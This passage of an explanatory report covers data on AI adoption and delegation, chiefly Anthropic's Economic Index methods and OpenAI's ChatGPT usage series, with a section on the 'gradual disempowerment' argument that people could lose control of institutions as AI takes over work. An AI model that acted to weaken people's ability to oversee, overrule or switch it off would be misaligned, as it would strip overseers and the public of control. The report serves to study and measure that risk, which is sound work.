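# Data sources on AI adoption and delegation, and what they show about human influence

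## Adoption, delegation and influence: what is being measured

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) systems record what people ask those systems to do. Statistical offices survey businesses about their use of AI, researchers follow employees inside single firms, and pollsters question workers and the public. Most of this work serves practical purposes, such as estimating how many firms use AI or which jobs it may change. Some researchers now also want to use the data to study whether people keep their say over the economy, government and their own lives as AI takes over more work.

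Adoption is whether a person or organisation uses AI at all, and statisticians usually report it as a share of people or firms. Delegation is handing a task or decision to an AI system. It ranges from having the system write a draft that somebody checks to letting it take an action that nobody reviews. Human influence is people's ability to shape what institutions and systems do, and to challenge or reverse it.

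Suppose a furniture retailer buys an AI assistant for its customer service team. The firm now counts as an adopter. At first the assistant only drafts replies, and an employee reads, corrects and sends each one. A year later the retailer lets the assistant settle complaints by itself, deciding who gets a refund and how much, and nobody looks at most of the cases. If a statistical office asks the firm in both years whether it uses AI, the answer is yes both times, so the survey shows no change in adoption even though delegation has grown a great deal.

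Whether anyone has lost influence depends on who sets the assistant's rules and who can check its work, overrule it or switch it off. In one version of the firm, the manager wrote the refund rules, reads a sample of cases every week and can easily switch the assistant off, and a customer whose claim the assistant refuses can reach an employee with the authority to pay. In another, the manager accepted the vendor's default rules and the customer has nobody to appeal to. Adoption is the same in both versions, and delegation is much the same. Within either version, an owner who now sees every complaint in one table may gain control while the service team loses its discretion over hard cases.

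### Delegation and authority

Delegation varies in more than the amount of work handed over. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility along with the task. It lists properties on which delegated tasks differ, including how hard the result is to verify, how closely the work is monitored, and whether it can be undone. Sending an email to a customer, unlike drafting one, cannot be undone. By that standard, the retailer delegated much more when it moved from drafts to settlements, even if the assistant wrote nearly the same text in both years.

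A person's signature on a decision is limited evidence that they controlled it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in management decisions, draws on the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 distinction between formal authority, which is the right on paper to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. An AI system that picks the options and frames the trade-offs between them can therefore gain real authority while a manager still signs off on every choice.

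A definition of influence has to cover what people can do in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines influence, in terms close to the definition above, as people's practical ability, through appropriate institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. The paper expresses this ability as a number between 0 and 1, but the number is conceptual shorthand, and no instrument measures it. It also doesn't show how influence is spread among people or which decisions they can still contest.

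### The gradual disempowerment argument

Much of the interest in measuring influence goes back to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. The paper starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states have served human interests tolerably well, partly because of explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because of implicit controls that arise from their dependence on people. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so it has a reason to keep them willing. A company needs employees, who can object, leave or refuse.

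When AI does the work better or more cheaply, the second sort of control weakens because the institution no longer needs the people. In the retailer's case, an employee who thought a refund policy unfair could have bent it or complained to the manager. Once the assistant settles the complaints, that small check is gone, although nobody set out to remove it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the explicit controls weaken too, and that losses in one domain cause losses in others because economic power shapes politics and culture, which in turn affect the economy. They think the process could end in a loss of influence that people could not in practice reverse, which they class as an existential catastrophe.

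*Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how competition might drive the process. The first firms and politicians to rely on AI do well, and their rivals copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price falls, or officials find that they do not understand a public service well enough to change it. This order of events matters for testing the hypothesis with data, because the early stage, in which people adopt AI successfully and are content with the results, is also what one would expect to see if the hypothesis were false.

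Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for measurement. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of gross domestic product (GDP), the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the amount of money that AI systems spend without supervision. Unsupervised spending is a more direct measure of influence than AI's share of GDP, because it at least concerns who decides. AI's share of GDP could rise steeply in an economy that people still direct. The paper leaves open how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

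*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an informal post, describes this difficulty in many of the proposals so far. Everyone could use AI to write all their code without losing power in any important sense. The post suggests combining adoption figures with interviews, and testing overseers by sending them cases they should flag. For example, the retailer could put a refund that plainly breaks its rules into an employee's approval queue. If the employee approves it, they are probably approving everything.

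### Doubts about the argument

The main objection to the argument is that people who hand work over to AI may end up with more power, since power need not be a fixed sum. Bales (2024) raises the underlying question, whether people must lose power when AI systems gain it, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper, develops the objection at more length. The writer observes that human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent, and that "aligned" AI systems, which reliably pursue what people want, could increase people's effective control over events. Wages might disappear, but people would still own capital and could tax whatever AI systems earned. They would also still decide which films, news and music sell, because they would be the buyers.

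The notes also concede that only a small fraction of people own much capital, and that a state that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to look after them. The writer expects power to concentrate in a few human hands, and guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is about ten times more likely than the disempowerment of everyone under aligned AI, though no data support that figure. The distinction between concentrated power and universal disempowerment still matters for measurement, because a population average could stay level while most people lost influence and a few gained it.

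*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* responds to the idea that everyone could have a personal AI to represent them. Its writer, a co-author of the original paper, agrees that this would help, but expects companies and states to have stronger systems. Companies now rely on human thinking, so a single person can sometimes outwit them. Someone relying on a cheap personal model would be less likely to outwit a company using its best model. A company's many AI systems could also coordinate more easily than the personal AIs of millions of separate people. This remains conjecture. The writer's research group had begun experiments on bargaining between AI systems, but cut them back almost entirely for lack of money.

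People also disagree about whether delegating is itself a loss. Michael Schrage, a fellow of the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, argues that each delegated decision transfers a little human agency to a machine, because people stop practising the judgment involved. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with an AI assistant, treats the loss of a skill as disempowering when the person needed it to see the situation accurately or to act on their own values. Someone who relies on satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars has lost a skill but, on this account, has not been disempowered. This narrower view is more useful for measurement because it identifies particular skills to look for. At the retailer, the skill to look for would be recognising an unfair settlement, which employees may never learn to do if they have never handled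 a complaint.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects on sociological grounds that scenarios of gradual loss of human influence include only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička expects conflict and reversals along the way, because societies notice what is happening to them, organise and resist. If he is right, a data series needs to record the firms that withdraw an AI assistant and the decisions that people take back, as well as new uses of AI.

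### Terms used in the data

A model is a program that has learned patterns from large amounts of data. Most models in these studies are language models, which take in text and produce text. An assistant such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT lets people use a model through a chat window.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. The programmer Simon Willison describes an agent as a model that uses tools in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again until it reaches the goal. Each of these actions is a tool call. To settle one complaint, the retailer's agent might make three tool calls, to look up the order, check the delivery record and issue the refund. Counts of tool calls therefore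 give long jobs more weight than short ones.

An agent's autonomy is also separate from its ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that a very capable agent has little autonomy if its user requires it to ask before every action.

Many firms use AI models only through their own software, which sends requests to a model through an application programming interface (API). The company that runs the model receives these requests but sees little of the system around them. Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into one session of work, and it may not see a review that happens afterwards. If the retailer's software holds every refund until an employee approves it, the agent could still appear to act alone in Anthropic's records.

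Usage logs are the records that an AI provider keeps of what people and programs ask its models to do. The logs are private and very large, so instead of reading them, researchers usually use a classifier, a model that sorts conversations or actions into categories. A classifier might label a conversation as legal advice, or rate how independently an agent acted. This protects users' privacy and lets researchers cover millions of records. But the classifier's mistakes end up in the results, and researchers often cannot check a label against the original text.

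Researchers need a fixed list of tasks to sort conversations by type of work. Several studies use the list from the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. One of these studies is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. A classifier compares each conversation with the task descriptions and picks the closest one. For example, a request for help with an angry customer's bill would match a task listed for customer service representatives.

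Workers and occupational experts supply much of the database's content, including ratings of each task's importance and frequency. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) reports 912 occupations with data of this kind as of the August 2026 release. A match identifies the kind of task but not the user's occupation, since the person asking about the bill could be the customer. The list also covers only paid occupations, so it has no natural place for a voter comparing candidates or a patient deciding on treatment.

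### Kinds of evidence

Sources count different units, and percentages with different units are not comparable. For example, the US Census Bureau's business survey counts firms, so its figures cannot be compared with a share of conversations. The last column of the table gives the quantity each kind of evidence mainly concerns.

| Kind of evidence | Who produces it | Unit of count | Main quantity |
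|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | AI developers | Conversation or message | Adoption by task, some delegation |
| Agent records | AI developers | Tool call, or turn (one stretch of work by the agent before it stops) | Delegation |
| Studies inside firms | Researchers with access to a company's staff or systems | Worker, team or task | Delegation |
| Business surveys | Statistical offices and central banks | Firm, sometimes weighted by number of employees | Adoption |
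| Surveys of people | Pollsters, universities and research institutes | Person | Adoption, reported delegation |
| Compilations | International bodies and universities | Country or published indicator | Adoption |
| Direct measures of influence | Academic researchers and AI developers | Conversation, in the study by Sharma and colleagues | Influence |

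## What Anthropic's records of Claude conversations show

Anthropic published the first report of its Economic Index in February 2025 and has issued five more, in March and September 2025 and in January, March and June 2026. As of early December 2026, the June report appears to be the latest. The series covers Claude.ai, the chat product, and the "first-party" API, which takes requests directly from developers' software rather than through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock.

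### How a conversation becomes a statistic

The pipeline starts with a random sample. The first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), used one million conversations from 16 to 23 December 2024. It excluded business customers, so conversations from a firm that buys Claude accounts for its staff do not appear. The chat samples of August and November 2025 also came only from individual plans.

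Anthropic counts conversations, so someone who opens ten chats in a week can count ten times. Handa and colleagues also counted by account and got nearly the same spread of occupations. But an account may not belong to a person doing ordinary work. In the September 2025 edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found that Utah ranked second to Washington, DC, in use per head. A notable part of Utah's traffic seemed to come from coordinated abuse, and the state had an unusually high share of fully delegated tasks. Their checks suggested that this did not drive the overall results.

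*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool of the same name that Anthropic uses to analyse the sample. A model reads each conversation and notes a few attributes, such as the topic, with instructions to omit anything private. Software then turns each note into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to notes with similar meanings, and uses these to group the notes. The tool discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. A model, again instructed to omit private details, writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a last check removes any summary that still contains them. Sharma and colleagues later used Clio in their study of disempowerment.

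To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated nearly 20,000 artificial chats on known topics. The tool recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that the grouping works on clear-cut material, but real conversations probably wander between topics more. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. However, Tamkin and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of privacy, because the mathematical methods that provide such guarantees are hard to apply to free-text summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might extract private information from Clio's output.

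For the Economic Index, Claude also matches each conversation to a task in O\*NET. It first decides whether the conversation could involve an occupational task, and the pipeline drops the conversation if it could not. The O\*NET list has 19,530 task descriptions, too many for the model to read at once, so Handa and colleagues arranged them in a tree with 12 broad categories at the top and 474 narrower ones in the middle. Claude starts at the top and picks the best branch at each level. If an employee of the furniture retailer asks for help answering a customer whose sofa arrived damaged, the search might go from business and customer service to handling complaints, and then to a single O\*NET task about resolving customers' problems.

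Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand and judged the match acceptable for 95% at the top of the tree, 91% in the middle and 86% at the level of single tasks. They also tried matching whole groups of similar conversations to tasks instead of matching conversations one by one. The two methods agreed closely for broad occupational categories, with a correlation of at least 0.95. For single tasks the correlation fell as low as 0.47, partly because many O\*NET tasks are near-duplicates. Statements about broad fields of work are therefore much more reliable than statements about particular tasks.

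Handa and colleagues also classed 23% of the conversations that passed the first filter as unrelated to work, and most of these still matched an occupational task. For example, someone planning their own meals is counted under a dietitian's tasks. When a task belongs to several occupations, the pipeline divides its conversations equally among them, so 900 conversations on a task that three occupations share add 300 to each. The first report's finding that computer and mathematical occupations account for 37% of use means only that 37% of conversations resemble the work of those occupations.

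Before release, the pipeline removes any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. For groups that Clio forms directly from users' requests, Appel and colleagues set the minimum at 500 conversations and 250 accounts. These limits protect users and reduce random noise, but they also hide rare uses, even those with large consequences. If four officials in a ministry used Claude to decide planning appeals, their conversations would not appear as a separate task.

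### Automation and augmentation

Claude next labels how the user worked with it. It chooses the style that appears most often in the conversation, or "none" if nothing fits. The examples in the table come from Handa and colleagues.

| Style | What the user does | Example | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a whole task with little further input | Asks Claude to format a technical document | Automation |
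| Feedback loop | Reports results back while Claude works on the task | Passes on each new error message from a program | Automation |
| Task iteration | Refines Claude's output over several rounds | Asks for concrete metrics in a draft marketing strategy | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Asks how neural networks work | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check the user's own work | Asks whether a database query is correct | Augmentation |

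The automation share is the sum of the first two styles:

automation share = directive share + feedback-loop share

*Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 45% of chats in the November 2025 data were automated in total and 32% were directive, so feedback loops made up about 13%.

The line between automation and augmentation separates some very similar conversations. Anthropic's June 2026 example of a feedback loop, which counts as automation, is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then asks for a more casual version. Under the instructions that Handa and colleagues gave their classifier, this looks more like task iteration, because the user is refining Claude's draft. In a feedback loop, under those instructions, the user mainly passes on results from outside the conversation. The first report would probably have counted the email conversation as augmentation.

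The person with the email read the draft, disliked the tone and had it changed, whichever label the conversation gets. Someone who asks for a single edit and sends the result unread also counts as automation, in the directive category. The automation share combines the two, although only the first person exercised any control over what was sent. Augmentation is just as mixed. If the retailer's manager asks Claude to explain which of two delivery firms is better and follows the answer without checking it, the conversation will probably be labelled learning, even though Claude has in effect made the choice.

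Handa and colleagues also checked the style labels on 150 conversations and agreed with Claude on 91% of them. They had permission to read these conversations because the users had sent Anthropic feedback, but that made the sample untypical. The 9% error rate would have little effect on the automation share if mistakes in the two directions cancelled out, but the share could be several points too high if Claude tended to mistake iteration for feedback loops.

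### The automation share from 2025 to 2026

In September 2025, Appel and colleagues added API records to the series, drawn from customers who accounted for about half of first-party API traffic. Each record is one request and its answer, sometimes from the middle of a longer job.

| Report | Dates of the data | Sample | Chat automation share | API automation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 16–23 December 2024 | 1 million chats | 43%, later restated as 41% | Not covered |
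| September 2025 | 4–11 August 2025 for chat; August 2025 for the API | 1 million of each | 49% | 77% |
| January 2026 | 13–20 November 2025 | 1 million of each | 45% | About 75% |
| March 2026 | 5–12 February 2026 | 1 million of each | 44% | Fell sharply; no figure in the main text |
| June 2026 | Spring 2026, sampled every day | A continuous slice of use | No overall figure in the main text | No overall figure in the main text |

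The 44% figure comes from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a set of second-hand notes on the March report. It is consistent with *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), which reports that augmentation in chat rose slightly.

Automation in chat rose by about three percentage points over fourteen months, from 41% to 44%, with a peak in August 2025. In September 2025, when automation first exceeded augmentation, Appel and colleagues wrote that users were entrusting Claude with more autonomy. In January 2026, Anthropic judged that the August peak had overstated the speed of the change, but that the underlying trend still pointed towards automation. Anthropic based this judgement on only a few data points and changed its methods between them.

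One change is to the base of the percentages. Handa and colleagues reported 43% automation and 57% augmentation, which total 100%. Anthropic now reports 41% and 56% for the same sample, with the remaining 3% of conversations in neither group. The first report presumably left those conversations out. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) compared the old 57% with the 52% for November 2025, which overstated the fall in augmentation by one percentage point because the two figures have different bases.

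The model that assigns the labels has a bigger effect. Appel and colleagues labelled the August data with a newer version of Claude than the second report had used. When they labelled the same conversations with the older version, the automation share was 45% instead of 49%. Anthropic switched versions again for the November data, and the share fell by four points. Anthropic describes the effect of such switches as modest, but here it could be as large as the change Anthropic is trying to measure. Labelling the November conversations with the classifier used for August would show how much of the fall came from users.

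The rise in directive conversations is better supported. Their share rose from 27% in the first sample to 39% in August 2025, and Appel and colleagues still found a significant rise with the older classifier. The rise also appeared across a wide range of occupational categories, so a shift towards tasks that people tend to delegate does not explain it. By November the share had fallen to 32%.

Automation is much more common in the API than in chat. In August 2025, 12% of API records showed augmentation, and automation was the more common pattern in 97% of tasks, compared with 47% of tasks in chat. This is partly because a program that sends one request and receives one answer has little opportunity to iterate. The records also leave out any review that follows Claude's answer, so people may still check some of the work counted as automated.

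Anthropic reports that automation fell sharply in the February 2026 API data, while augmentation rose only slightly. If both are right, the share of records that fit no style must have grown considerably. This may be because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had come to supply a large part of the API sample. It splits a coding job into many small requests, and a single request from the middle of a job may contain too little information for the classifier. Since measured automation fell as agents took over more of the traffic, the drop is weak evidence that people are delegating less.

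### When the mix of use changes

An overall automation share can move even if nobody changes how they use any product. Take a made-up provider whose chats are 40% automated and whose agent sessions are 80% automated. If *a* is the fraction of use that consists of agent sessions, the total is:

automation share = 40% × (1 − *a*) + 80% × *a*

If chats are 40% automated, agent sessions are 80% automated, and agent sessions make up 10% of use, then 44% of all use is automated (36% from chats plus 8% from agent sessions). If agent sessions grow to 50% of use, the total rises by 16 points to 60% (20% plus 40%), even though the rates for chats and agent sessions haven't changed.

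Delegation has still risen, because a larger share of the work now goes to a product in which people delegate more. But the rise does not show that people have become more willing to hand over any given task, and a forecast that assumes they have would go wrong once agent sessions stopped growing. To separate a change in willingness from a change in product mix, a provider has to publish the delegated share for each product along with each product's share of total use. Anthropic did something similar in June 2026 when it divided the autonomy gap between Claude Code and its other products into differences on the same output and differences in the mix of outputs.

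The mix of users also affects the automated share. According to Business Data Solutions, 38.1% of chats by people who had signed up within the previous six months were directive and 11.7% were feedback loops, so 49.8% were automated. For longer-standing users, the figures were 29.4% and 12.1%, for a total of 41.5%. A wave of new users would therefore raise the overall share for a time. The February 2026 sample overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, and Anthropic notes that these brought in many first-time users. Without those users, the automated share of chats might have fallen further.

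These figures also count against Appel and colleagues' earlier suggestion that people might delegate more as they gain experience and confidence. Anthropic made this point in March 2026, reporting that the most experienced users iterate more. They also succeed more often, by about three percentage points among users doing the same narrowly defined task. But early users may have been more skilled from the start, and people who tried Claude and gave up are missing from the data. Only a study that follows the same users over time could show whether experience changes how much they delegate.

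Coding has been moving out of chat as well. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% in Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API. Anthropic describes this as a move from augmentative use in chat to more automated workflows. If so, the chat data miss some of the increase in delegation. When a user who once went through code with Claude line by line starts giving the whole job to Claude Code, the chat data show only one fewer conversation.

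Percentages also don't show volume. If the number of chats doubled while the automation share fell from 49% to 45%, there would be 90 automated chats for every 49 before. The number of tasks people hand over may matter more for human influence than the proportion does.

### The five primitives

In January 2026 Anthropic added five basic measures for describing conversations, which it calls economic primitives. Claude produces them by answering set questions about each transcript.

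- **Task complexity** includes how long a skilled person would need without AI, how long the work takes with it, and whether the user brings several tasks to one conversation.
- **Human and AI skills** cover the years of education needed to understand the prompt and the answer, and whether the user could have done the task without Claude.
- **Use case** is work, coursework or personal use.
- **AI autonomy** is a score from 1 to 5 for how far the user leaves decisions to Claude.
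- **Task success** is Claude's judgement of whether it completed the task.

The autonomy score measures how much Claude decides, which can be little even when a user hands over a whole task. A request to translate a paragraph into French, for example, is highly automated but leaves Claude few decisions to make. In the November 2025 data, the API was far more automated than chat, yet chat users gave Claude more autonomy on average. Using the automation share to compare how much Claude decides would therefore have ranked the two channels in the wrong order.

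A score on this scale does not measure what is at stake. A score of 4 could apply to Claude planning a birthday party or drawing up a staff rota that decides who works at Christmas. Anthropic reports that software development and help with managing everyday life both average about 3.5 out of 5, although a professional without AI would take an estimated 3.3 hours on the first sort of task and 1.8 hours on the second.

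The most useful of the new measures for studying influence may be whether users could have done the task without Claude, because people who can still do a task themselves can take it back. Claude estimated that users could have completed 96% of the everyday requests and 82% of the software requests on their own. Across all chats, Business Data Solutions puts the share of tasks beyond the user's own ability at 12.1% in November and 12.2% in February. The change is tiny, and a conversation alone gives a model little evidence of what the user can do. A long rise would still deserve attention, although it could mean either that people were losing skills or that they were attempting things they could never do before.

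Anthropic acknowledges that these measures are rough. Its researchers compared the chat classifiers with a person's ratings on a small set of transcripts, tested the API versions on internal and artificial data, and dropped classifiers that performed poorly. They aimed for "directional accuracy", meaning that a higher score should usually go with more of the quality in question. By that standard, the rise in average chat autonomy from 3.38 to 3.41 between November and February, reported by Business Data Solutions, is too small to support a conclusion. With a million conversations, almost any difference is statistically significant, but that only rules out sampling chance and doesn't correct a classifier's bias. Task success has an additional weakness because Claude is rating its own work. It rated 67% of chats and 49% of API records as successful.

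In the Index's use-case measure for November 2025, Claude classed only 46% of chats as work, 35% as personal and 19% as coursework. By February 2026 personal use had risen to 42% and coursework had fallen to 12%, partly because students in many countries were on holiday. Fewer than half of the chats behind the Index's chat automation share are therefore work, and the mix changes with the school calendar.

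### Continuous sampling and output labels

Until 2026 each report relied on about a week of data, and some weeks are unusual. The June 2026 report instead used a small sample of conversations from every day. Anthropic found that personal use in chat and Cowork, a product in which Claude works as an agent on longer tasks, rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A sample from that week alone would have overstated how often people usually ask Claude about tax.

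Daily sampling should make future trends easier to trust, but it is another change that makes new data harder to compare with old. The June report combines chat with Cowork, while the earlier series covered Claude.ai alone. Anthropic also moved to a newer version of the occupational codes in March, which complicates comparing tasks across reports.

The June report also labels each conversation by its main output, which Anthropic calls an artifact. The classifier has more than 30 categories and found an output in 93% of conversations. Explanations were the most common, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. These labels are more informative about delegation than O\*NET tasks, because some outputs leave much more room for choice. Translations and calculations score low on autonomy, while apps, games and presentations score high.

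The guidance category is relevant to human influence. More than 80% of the conversations that produced guidance were personal, a kind of use that O\*NET covers poorly. The label shows that Claude gave advice, but not whether the person followed it, also asked a friend, or ignored it. The rest of the Index also lacks data on what people did with Claude's answers. Handa and colleagues pointed out that users may edit an answer after copying it out of the chat window, so true augmentation could be higher than they measured. The data also wouldn't show whether people used answers without checking them.

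Anthropic began to supplement its logs in April 2026 with a survey of Claude users. It also ran a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude usage and received aggregate results. Outside access matters because Anthropic builds the model and otherwise defines the categories, uses its own model to assign conversations to them, and decides which results to publish. It releases much of the underlying data, so others can reanalyse the totals, but they cannot check the labels against the conversations.

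These records cover only Anthropic's customers, who write a lot of code. They exclude people who draft letters with ChatGPT or use an assistant inside office software. The Index may therefore change because people switch between companies, even if they delegate as much overall as before.

### Observed exposure

In a March 2026 report on the labour market, Anthropic combined its usage data with an older measure of exposure, the economists' term for whether AI could do a task or speed it up. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues had rated each O\*NET task 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. These ratings measure theoretical exposure, meaning what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

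Observed exposure counts a task only if it is theoretically feasible and the logs show enough work-related use of Claude for it. Fully automated use gets full weight and augmentative use gets half. Anthropic then averages the results across an occupation's tasks, weighting each task by the time workers spend on it. Suppose a service employee at the furniture retailer spends 40% of the day on billing questions, 30% drafting replies and 30% on the telephone. If the logs show automated use for billing, augmentative use for drafting and no use for telephone calls, observed exposure is 40% plus half of 30%, or 55%.

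For computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure is 94% and observed exposure is 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any single occupation, at 75%, and data entry keyers are at 67%. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have no observed exposure because their tasks appeared too rarely in the data to count.

In these percentages, a task counts as covered once enough use of it appears anywhere in Claude's traffic, even if most workers still do it by hand. The 75% for programmers therefore does not mean that Claude does three-quarters of their work. The totals also depend on the choice to give augmentation half weight. Since the logs include only Claude, actual use of AI is likely to be wider than the observed figure suggests. The theoretical figure is out of date because it is based on what language models could do in early 2023.

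Anthropic treats the gap between the two figures as room for growth, and expects observed use to spread as models improve. But besides the limits of the models, it mentions legal constraints, the need for particular software and steps at which a person has to verify the work. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising refills of prescription drugs as fully feasible, but Anthropic has not seen Claude do it. If the reason is that a pharmacist has to approve each refill, that part of the gap is due to human control. It would then matter a great deal whether the gap closed because the software improved or because somebody removed the approval requirement, but the measure records both in the same way.

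Observed exposure can be compared with what happens to workers, which bears on Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people keep some influence because institutions need their labour. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. It did find that people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations at a rate about 14% lower than in 2022, though this result was only just statistically significant. Some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different ones or gone back to education.

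## Usage studies of ChatGPT and other assistants

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), so ChatGPT's records cover a much wider public than Claude's. OpenAI labels its records by what a user wants from a message, while Anthropic labels its records by how the user and the model share the work. Microsoft and Perplexity have studied their own assistants with other labeling schemes.

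### The 2025 baseline

In September 2025, OpenAI economists and academic colleagues, including David Deming of Harvard, published the working paper *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). It covers the use of consumer accounts from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults were using ChatGPT. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *How people are using ChatGPT*, puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations. According to Harvard, the researchers classified messages by content using about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Software removed identifying details, language models labeled the messages, and no researcher read them.

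One label records the user's intent. In an "asking" message, the user wants information or advice, as when an employee of the furniture retailer types "Must a customer return a broken sofa before we refund it?" In a "doing" message, the user wants ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task, as in "Write to the customer and offer a refund." In an "expressing" message, the user shares a view or feeling but wants neither of these, as in "I can't face another complaint today."

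Asking made up 49% of messages, doing 40% and expressing 11%. At work, doing was the largest category, at 56% according to a summary by UNU, the United Nations University, which leaves 44% for asking and expressing together. These figures also limit how common doing can have been outside work. If *w* is the share of messages that concern work and *d* is the share of doing among the rest, then:

40% = 56% × *w* + *d* × (1 − *w*)

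The share of messages related to work fell from 47% to 27% over roughly the period of the sample. "Doing" therefore made up between 26% and 34% of messages outside work, depending on whether the average work share was closer to 47% or 27%.

The fall in *w* corresponds to the paper's best-known result, a rise in non-work messages from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later, as summarized in eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document* (2025). Chatterji and colleagues found that work messages also grew in number, but more slowly. Since their share fell from 47% to 27%, total messages must have grown by more than 74% for the number of work messages to rise.

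A change in the mix of uses can by itself change the overall share of doing, as it can with Anthropic's automation share. If doing stays at 56% of work messages and 30% of other messages while work messages fall from 47% to 27% of the total, the overall share of doing drops from 42% to 37%.

The doing category also includes requests that delegate very little. Writing accounted for about 40% of work messages, and two-thirds of all writing requests were to edit, critique or translate text that the user had supplied. A request to correct the grammar in a reply the user has already written to a customer will usually count as doing, and so will a request to write the whole reply.

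### OpenAI Signals

OpenAI (2026) turned this research into a regular data series, OpenAI Signals, in February 2026. The latest release, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues' *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (2026), came out on 26 October. It covers one million consumer messages from adults for each month from July 2024 to September 2026 and uses the same classifier instructions as the 2025 paper. To protect users, OpenAI adds a little random noise to each figure and withholds results for very small groups.

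The figures below come from Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026), a journalist's analysis of all 24 spreadsheets in the release.

| Share of consumer messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Help with programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
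| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |

The non-work share of messages reached 67.8% in September 2026. This figure is not directly comparable with the paper's 73%, which comes from an earlier series. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, explains that OpenAI raised the monthly sample from 300,000 to one million messages and restated the earlier months. In the restated series, the non-work share has grown by 19 percentage points from 48.4% in July 2024, whereas the paper had 53% for June 2024.

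The users have also changed. Adults under 25 sent 39.3% of messages in July 2024 and 30.6% in September 2026, while the share for people with typically feminine first names rose from 42.2% to 51.8%. About three-quarters of messages on the free plan are unrelated to work. Some of the fall in work use may therefore come from new users, while existing users behave much as before.

OpenAI's August 2026 release, *From asking to doing*, reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it. Outside work, "asking" is still the largest category. These figures compare work and non-work use in the same period, so they cannot show the change over time that the title suggests. Changes in the mix of uses would by themselves move the share of doing in both directions, since growth in personal use lowers it and growth in image requests raises it.

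Most of the differences between countries concern adoption. In the second quarter of 2026, Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed furthest in OpenAI's ranking of countries by messages per person. In France and Czechia, users aged 35 and over increased their share of messages by more than ten percentage points in a year. Images and other media make up more than a tenth of messages in Brazil and Colombia, compared with 7.8% worldwide. A request for a picture is a request for an output, so a country's share of doing could rise because its people make more images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) announced data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, which researchers could use to compare kinds of work.

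Making decisions is the most common work use of ChatGPT in the United States, at 21.6% of work messages, according to Rijo's *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026). The share for giving advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year. These labels describe the subject of a request, so they don't show who made the decision. If a manager asks which plan to choose and follows the answer, the message would count as "asking", so a rising share of "doing" messages is a poor warning sign that people are losing real authority.

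OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed the same accounts over time and found that, six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. This is firmer evidence of deepening use than a comparison of old and new customers, but it measures only volume and variety. To study delegation, OpenAI would have to track changes in what the same users ask for and how they check the answers.

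### What the consumer data leave out

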